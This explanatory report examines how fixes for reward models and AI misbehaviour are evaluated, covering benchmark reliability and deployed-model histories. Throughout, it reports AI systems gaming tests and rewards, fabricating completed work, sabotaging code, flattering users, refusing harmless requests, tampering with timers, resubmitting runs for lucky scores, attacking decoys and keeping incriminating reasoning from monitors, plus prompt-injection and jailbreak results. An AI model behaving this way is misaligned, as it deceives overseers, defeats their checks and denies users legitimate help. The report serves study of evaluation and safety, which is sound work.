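Having experts rate a fully trained policy for every possible fix would take too long and cost too much, so developers usually choose between fixes using cheaper scores. For a repaired reward model, the usual score is accuracy on preference pairs held out of its training, or on a public benchmark built from similar comparisons. For a retrained policy, the score often comes from an automated safety test, in which a program or another model grades the policy's answers.

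### What accuracy measures

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the highest score. The first widely used public benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), has a good and a bad answer for each prompt, and covers chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the right answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original benchmark.

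Such a test can easily miss the effect of a fix. In Baldo and colleagues' experiment, the retraining that failed to stop overoptimisation raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in 1,000.

A successful repair might not have looked very different. Suppose an exploit decides the outcome in 1% of test pairs. A repair that takes the reward model from always wrong to always right on those pairs raises accuracy by only one percentage point, less than the random error on 1,000 pairs. Yet a policy trained on the unrepaired model might put the exploit in most of its answers, because training changes how often the policy gives each kind of answer, while test accuracy weights each kind by how often it appears in the test data.

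### Benchmark scores and the policies that result

Researchers can check a benchmark by training a policy on each of many reward models and seeing whether the higher-scoring ones produce better policies. Early results were discouraging. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy quality, and reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies in terms of quality. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Yanjun Chen et al., 2024) found that moderately accurate reward models could train better policies than highly accurate ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results among the top reward models.

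Malik and colleagues tested two uses of a reward model separately. In the first, an 8-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and the reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, the average score of the chosen answers correlated with the reward model's benchmark score at 0.87.

In the second, they used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy with reinforcement learning. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

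| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Score when picking from 16 answers | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and training prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from a different model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

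The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were the best at picking answers, but training with them barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute the small gains to a mismatch between those reward models and the policy. They found the same pattern with four other benchmarks, and advise developers to copy a high-scoring model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

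The correlation with training results, calculated from the published scores, is 0.72 for all 17 reward models but −0.72 without the three that learned from reversed preferences. Among the remaining 14, the correlation with results from picking answers is 0.66. A benchmark can therefore look useful for training mainly because the sample includes very bad reward models that nobody would have chosen.

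A developer repairing a reward model usually keeps its base model and most of its data, so the candidate repairs belong in the first row of the table. In that row, the benchmark scores span 19 points, the policies' scores span only 1.2, and the two have a slight negative correlation. The benchmark could hardly have predicted such small differences between policies.

Larger differences might have appeared with longer training. Malik and colleagues reported each policy's best checkpoint, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would have scored as well as one that stayed good. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about overoptimisation, which many fixes are meant to prevent. Picking the best of 16 answers is also mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of only 1.8 by the best-of-n formula.

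Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ruled out one possible explanation for the weak link, that the benchmark and the final evaluation reward different things. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. The same gold reward model labelled the pairs used to measure accuracy and scored the trained policies, and the pairs used the same prompts as the training. The correlation between accuracy and improvement was still below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

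Other recent benchmarks report stronger links. In *PRMB* (2026), which covers counselling conversations, benchmark scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply a sample of nine reward models, which is too few to show which benchmark predicts better. *PRMB* also measured quality by similarity to a reference counsellor's wording, which is a rough proxy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge answers tailored to individual users, claims a stronger correlation than competing benchmarks with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning results.

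*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The share of correct verdicts predicted training results poorly, but a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with training results on one dataset. This makes sense, because a reward model that prefers the better answer only because it is longer will get the verdict right and still teach the policy to write more. However, the paper also promotes a method for improving those reasons, so the score needs independent testing.

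### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders answers, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one whose scores for the policy's own answers vary more. For example, suppose two equally accurate reward models rank every answer identically, but one gives scores from 0 to 1 and the other from 0.49 to 0.51. The second produces updates about 50 times weaker. Some training algorithms divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would cancel the difference in this example.

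The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to a weak policy's answers but nearly equal scores to a strong policy's, so no single benchmark score can predict how well the reward model will train both.

Shang and colleagues show that some errors in a reward model do no harm, and that some help. In the simplest version of their analysis, training raises an answer's log-probability, before rescaling, at a rate of

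(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose an excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.818. The formula gives 0.0018 for the excellent answer and 0.16 for the mediocre one, so the policy learns the mediocre answer about 90 times as fast. It can then keep giving the mediocre answer for a very long time, because it almost never produces the excellent one to learn from.

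If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the rate for that answer becomes slightly negative and the excellent answer takes over. This error improves the policy even though it lowers the reward model's accuracy, so a fix that corrects it raises accuracy but slows the policy's progress, without creating any new exploit.

The proof covers a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a neural network, but Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each prompt imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could make it learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both sometimes taught it to meet both. In other cases, splitting the reward worked and the stricter reward failed.

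They used this analysis to adjust the accuracy score so that it doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the bad answers score below the policy's current average, since training discourages those answers anyway. The adjusted score usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

### Choosing the best of many fixes

Even a score that measures the right thing becomes misleading when developers use it to choose from many candidates. Suppose a developer tries 20 fixes that do nothing, so that each reward model's true accuracy remains 78.5%, and tests each on 1,000 pairs. The standard error of each result is

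√(0.785 × 0.215 / 1,000) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

If the 20 errors are independent, the highest result will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the highest-scoring useless fix will appear to gain about 2.4 points.

Developers normally test every fix on the same pairs, so the errors in the scores are not independent, but each fix's effect can be measured more precisely. Suppose each fix changes the reward model's ranking of 40 of the 1,000 pairs, and each change is equally likely to correct a ranking or make it wrong. The standard error of the change in accuracy is then √40 / 1,000, or 0.63 points, and the best of the 20 fixes would appear to gain about 1.2 points by chance. To conclude at the usual 5% level that the best fix is a real improvement, the developer would need a gain of about 1.8 points, or 29 rankings corrected and 11 made wrong.

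Pairing reduces the error, but the winning fix's measured gain still tends to be too high because the fix was chosen for its score. Testing the winner once more on new pairs removes this bias, because a useless fix then has an expected gain of zero. However, developers soon start using the new pairs to choose the next fix, and then have to collect more.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a way to reuse a hidden test set many times. The developer can query it only through a program, which compares a fix's score on the open data with its score on the hidden data. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the open score, which reveals very little about the hidden set. Otherwise, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. The hidden set then becomes less reliable mainly when the developer overfits the open data, and it can answer a large number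 of other queries. But the noise and the threshold can hide small gains, so the method suits large test sets better than one with 1,000 pairs.

Researchers have good evidence that reusing a test does less damage than this theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image-classification benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but the models stayed in almost the same order, and models that improved on the old tests improved at least as much on the new ones. If researchers had mostly been fitting quirks of the old tests, the most recent models should have lost much of their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

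This is reassuring about large tests and large improvements. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 points, and the best models were many points ahead of the early ones. A developer comparing fixes that differ by half a point on 1,000 pairs could much more easily choose the wrong one. The new image tests also measured the same skill as the old ones, so they could not show whether a benchmark matches what users want.

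Developers could at least report the uncertainty in these scores, but many researchers do not. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### Safety training that worked only in chat

Larger samples don't help if a test leaves out the situations in which a failure persists. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways its training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code when working as a programming agent.

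The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, using RLHF on chat-like prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well on chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks, where it takes actions with tools instead of only answering. A developer who relied on the chat tests would have concluded that the fix had worked. In this report's terms it was a partial fix, because the remaining failures existed before the safety training.

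It worked better to widen the range of safety training, to prevent the cheating, or to use inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits the cheating. With inoculation, the model still learned to cheat but no longer generalised from cheating to other misbehaviour. The researchers deliberately made cheating easy to discover, so the experiment does not measure how often this happens in normal development. But it shows that a safety test can give the wrong answer when it resembles the safety training more closely than it resembles the model's later work.

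### Automated search for alignment fixes

AI agents can now try fixes far faster than people can, which makes the choice of test more important. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to retrain small language models to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, compliance with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) and obedience to instructions hidden in documents (prompt injection). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each proposed method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

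The agents optimised three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any benchmark does not improve. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%.

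The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. They had no access to a further benchmark, which tested the same failure on different material. For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the original model on this hidden benchmark.

The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and kept a separate measure, Petri, for the final check. In Petri, one model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test, whose worst behaviour is then rated from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the original model on almost every failure and conversation length. This careful design makes the improvements much more believable than the agents' own best scores, each of which was the highest of roughly 150.

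Using several benchmarks was essential. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). They repeated the test with three teams that each optimised a different jailbreak benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks it had not optimised was close to zero.

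Higher scores on the optimised benchmarks also stopped predicting better behaviour after a point. For two failures, the researchers ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking, with these average ratings (lower is safer):

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
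| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks separated poor methods from decent ones but were little help in identifying the best of the decent ones. RewardBench 2 had the same limitation for reward models. The worst method shown for deception had improved scores on every benchmark the agents optimised, yet it made the model more deceptive in conversation. With only four methods per failure, it is unclear whether real performance stops improving halfway up the range of benchmark scores or improves too little to detect.

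### What the side-effect checks allowed

Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly reduced scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction following. These checks were fairly weak because each used only 200 or 300 questions, so a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before the method failed. All ten reported methods passed, although instruction-following scores fell for every one of them, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

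Any one of these drops could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten results would be drops only about one time in a thousand. The results are not fully independent, because they share test questions and some share an original model, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation. The fixes reduced the failures they targeted and probably made the models worse at following instructions. Whether the models got worse overall depends on how much each of these effects matters to the user.

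To test more directly whether fixing one failure brings out another, the researchers had agents work on ten failures at once in two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Petri supplied the score, so it could no longer serve as an independent check. Fixes generally did not bring out other failures among the ten. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 116 of 340 methods improved all ten, and in the larger model 141 of 227 did. Small trade-offs were common, especially in helping with harmful tasks, but only two methods across both models made any of the ten failures significantly worse.

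The main trade-off was with helpfulness. Chen and colleagues had expected agents to improve safety by making models refuse more, so they rejected methods that measurably increased needless refusals. In the 32-billion-parameter run, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed this check, and the best method that passed reached 21.6. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 made models refuse too much. Without the check, the search would have selected a model that seemed to have improved more than twice as much but was noticeably less willing to help.

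Both winning methods only just met the limit. The smaller model's was exactly at the limit to three decimal places, and the larger model's cleared it by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10. A search that maximises one score subject to a limit on another tends to use up whatever the limit allows, including its margin of error, so the limit needs to be strict enough that a method exactly at it would still be acceptable.

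Some agents also exploited the random error in the scores. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One of these reruns reached the top three in its ranking. Changing the ranking only when a score beats the previous best by a clear margin would make such reruns less rewarding. None of the reported methods came from detected cheating, but these figures exclude any cheating the monitor missed.

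All of this depended on failures that researchers already knew how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that where people find it hard to judge whether alignment research is correct, automated researchers could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other models notice, leaving developers falsely confident. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such research. They also did not test whether their fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model in commercial development might well go through next.

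## Records from deployed AI systems

Users test a released model in ways no researcher planned. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made the model more sycophantic. Records of deployed models cover longer sequences of fixes than the experiments do, but each release combines many changes, and developers write most of the records themselves.

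### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

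The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up this way. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If one change gives feedback a weight of 0.2 and leaves the main signal with 0.8, the candid answer wins by 0.4 points. A second change that also shifts 0.2 of the weight from the main signal to feedback would be equally harmless alone. With both changes, feedback has a weight of 0.4, and the flattering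 answer wins by 0.2 points.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave this more weight than the testers' doubts.

That trial was not a held-out measure, because OpenAI's metrics for such trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used. A model trained to win approval would probably have done well in the trial whether or not its answers had improved.

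The evidence for the cause is weaker than the evidence for the failure. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, it named the new reward signal but called this an early assessment, and it did not report retraining the model without the signal. The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the testers, but he was interpreting OpenAI's own post, so his agreement is not independent confirmation. OpenAI accepted this criticism and promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over qualitative doubts even when trials looked good.

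### GPT-5 and the change towards warmth

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI trained against sycophancy directly. It scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, gives these results:

| Model | Sycophancy score in offline tests (lower is better) | Change in live use, compared with GPT-4o |
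|---|---|---|
| Latest GPT-4o | 0.145 | |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 | Not reported |

The live results are better evidence than the offline test, because that test closely resembled the training. But the live results were preliminary, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so they do not isolate the effect of the new reward.

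*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 release, warns that training against visible flattery may eventually teach models to flatter less obviously. A score based on recognisable flattery could not detect that change. The commentary also accepts that making GPT-4o's kind of flattery subtler was a large improvement.

OpenAI removed its older models from ChatGPT's menu when it released GPT-5, and many users disliked the new model. According to Surge AI, a company that sells training data, some found it stiff and robotic compared with the older ones. This could have been a side effect of the sycophancy training, but it could also have come from any other difference between the models or from users' attachment to GPT-4o, which Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* discusses.

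About a week later, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". The announcement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, said that the model would now say things like "Good question", which OpenAI distinguished from flattery, and that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, but it gave no figures. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how praising a user's question differs from sycophancy. A test that doesn't count such phrases as sycophancy would show no rise however often the model used them. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that "Great question!" was appearing in replies where it hadn't before.

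OpenAI had no mature test at that time for a related problem, emotional dependence on the model. In October, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* published new tests comparing the version of 15 August, the date of the warmth change, with a later update. More than 170 mental-health experts had helped with the update. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health. The August version had a serious weakness, but OpenAI did not report scores for GPT-5 before the warmth change, so these figures cannot show whether that change made it worse.

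The improvement seems to have lasted. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on that August's ChatGPT update, six models scored between 96.1% and 98.9% on emotional reliance in simulated conversations. That test differs from the one used in October 2025, so the scores are not directly comparable.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI traced a less serious failure more convincingly. After it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The increase continued with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the model. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere in ChatGPT.

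OpenAI then compared training answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with these words. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins also became more common without those instructions, at almost the same relative rate. Some of the model's answers had also become training examples for later models, which probably reinforced the habit.

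In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 but rose again in GPT-5.5, because that model had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool. GPT-5.5 had never fully received the fix, so the rise doesn't show that removing the reward failed, though the order of events alone could suggest it.

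### Refusals and safe completions

In 2022, the crowd workers who compared answers from Anthropic's assistant tended to reward evasive replies to harmful questions. The assistant learned to refuse controversial questions, and sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's researchers then trained a new version to explain its objections instead. Even so, when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier Claude models had often refused unnecessarily and said the new ones did so less.

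OpenAI's earlier models learned either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether a request seemed acceptable. OpenAI found that this worked for openly malicious requests but was brittle when the user's intention was unclear. It worked especially poorly in biology and computer security, where a general answer may be safe even when detailed instructions would be dangerous.

With GPT-5, OpenAI switched to "safe completions". Training now depends on whether the answer is safe, instead of whether the user seems to mean harm, and rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. The model can therefore explain how something works and leave out the steps that would help an attacker. This changes what the reward measures, whereas the over-refusal fix that Yao and colleagues tested mostly changed how many points the model earned for refusing and for answering.

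OpenAI reports that the new method improved both safety and helpfulness in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5's reasoning version with its predecessor, o3. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence because GPT-5 and o3 also differed in other ways. The fast version of GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on requests for help with illegal acts but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content violations to be low in severity.

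Later safety scores for ChatGPT's models also moved in both directions. OpenAI ran several of them on the same set of difficult conversations and recorded the share of replies that did not break its rules:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 update | June 2026 update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illegal acts | 93.4% | 95.7% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
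| Self-harm | 84.6% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Sexual content | 88.8% | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Gore | 81.2% | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |

The score for illegal acts improved with every release. The scores for gore and sexual content fell, recovered, and fell again, and OpenAI calls the final drop in both statistically significant. The table does not measure needless refusals, so it cannot show whether these scores fell because the model became more helpful. OpenAI tested the models without ChatGPT's separate safeguards, which include a filter for graphic sexual content.

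GPT-5.6 Sol also did significantly worse than the June model in simulated conversations about self-harm, with 90.1% acceptable replies compared with 96.7%. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in trials with real users, and it released the model while promising to investigate the discrepancy. A live trial had also given better results than another check in April 2025, but the newer trial was much better evidence because it measured the failure itself rather than whether users liked the answers.

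The next release seems to have improved on both sides of the trade-off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It is important that OpenAI measured both kinds of refusal, because Astra could have refused more of these requests while also refusing more harmless ones.

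### Hidden instructions, where the fix held

The clearest lasting success concerns prompt injection, or instructions hidden in what the model reads. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives the share of known attacks that successive models resisted:

| Where the attack was hidden | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services, such as email | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
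| Search results and other tool outputs | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | Not reported | 91.0% |

The improvement on connected services held through three releases after GPT-5.2. This is encouraging because adversarial failures are usually the hardest to fix permanently. OpenAI has recently been automating the attacker so that the model trains against new attacks.

But resisting known attacks is easier than resisting a persistent attacker. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, allowed 15 attempts at each scenario from a set of 1,810 attacks. At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 27.0% of scenarios against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra, so the defence was improving but still incomplete.

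### Cheating on coding tasks

Rates of test-cheating are harder to compare, because the tests keep changing. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that in early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found attempted reward hacking in 1 to 2% of o3's runs on its tasks. In one run, o3 had to make a program faster. It copied the answer from the reference program, and later tampered with the timer. The same post describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned to write code that handled the test cases as exceptions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported that they were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts.

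For GPT-5, OpenAI tried to reduce a closely related failure, in which the model claimed to have done work it had not done. It built training tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as coding without the necessary network access, and rewarded the model for admitting what it could not do. It also disabled search tools and removed images that users' questions referred to. Here OpenAI credits both the training environments and the reward.

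| Test | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reports on coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers when the browsing tool was broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers when the image was missing | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions it failed to decline (AbstentionBench) | 56% | 47% |

Deception fell by 64 to 90% on the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks. Failures on AbstentionBench, a public benchmark of unanswerable questions, fell by only 16%. The fix helped much more in situations like those OpenAI had prepared for than it did elsewhere.

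By June 2026, related problems had eased in chat but worsened in coding work. OpenAI replayed past conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of the earlier model and had a monitor label the results. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, false claims of completed work fell by about 30% compared with GPT-5.5. In coding work inside OpenAI, seriously misaligned actions became more common but remained rare. The company had seen the model cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. In one case, the model reported that it had computed and verified an equation, but its script had only filled in the expected answer. OpenAI suspects this came partly from the model's greater persistence. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar split between chat and agent work in their experiment.

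METR (2026) then found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often to measure. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR counted cheating:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
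| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Neither extreme is satisfactory, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR considered none of the estimates robust. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, but it warns that prompts and instruction wording also affect this rate.

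OpenAI reports a large improvement in the next model, GPT-6 Astra. In one test, models tried to break into very difficult software targets to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI hid another string in the test infrastructure, which was easier to attack but outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on this decoy in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks during training but had not built training tasks around such decoys, so the result is some evidence that the fix carried over to a new situation. In another test, written after Astra was trained, attempts to get around a warning or a blocked action fell from 64% to 19%.

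In a simulation of coding work at OpenAI, the monitor raised about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but this result is harder to interpret. The monitor judges the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there, so some of the drop could reflect less disclosure instead of better behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, raises this possibility, and METR had warned in June that fewer visible faults in future models might mean the models had learned to evade detection. This objection applies less to the decoy result, which counts attacks on the decoy regardless of what the model writes in its reasoning.

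### Reading developers' reports

OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to changes throughout training, from the data used at the start to the grading used in reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't tell from such a report how much each change contributed. Developers could measure this by training models with and without a given change, as OpenAI says it did for safe completions, but this is expensive for a large model.

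Comparisons between releases can also favour the newer model. OpenAI builds its difficult safety conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of ordinary conversations, independently of each other. On a test made up entirely of the older model's failures, that model scores 0% and the newer one about 90%, although neither is better. A fix that only moved failures to different conversations would look like a large improvement. OpenAI's real tests are less extreme, but it acknowledges the same bias in its tests of attacks designed to defeat earlier models. For Astra, half of the prompts in one such test came from an attacker program that had not supplied training data. Those prompts check whether the defence works on unfamiliar attacks, but they do not remove the advantage over older models.

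Correcting a measure can also reverse a comparison between models. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and the older GPT-5 scored 63.1. But longer answers have more chances to meet the test's criteria, and GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, compared with 2,904 for GPT-5. After OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7.

Outside tests help, but they are not always fully independent. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Comparisons between companies are even weaker evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that developers use different test procedures, numbers of attempts and judges. It treats a system card as good evidence of what a developer says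 it did, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

As in the engineering histories, successful fixes are documented less than failures. OpenAI wrote two posts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update and one about goblins, but only one sentence reporting that "calculator hacking" was absent from the simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol. In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, a model used its web tool to do sums while acting as if it had searched. The record of a success can also stop once the test becomes too easy. OpenAI dropped its old prompt-injection tests from the Astra card because recent models had nearly perfect scores, so readers of later cards could not tell from those tests whether the old weakness had come back.
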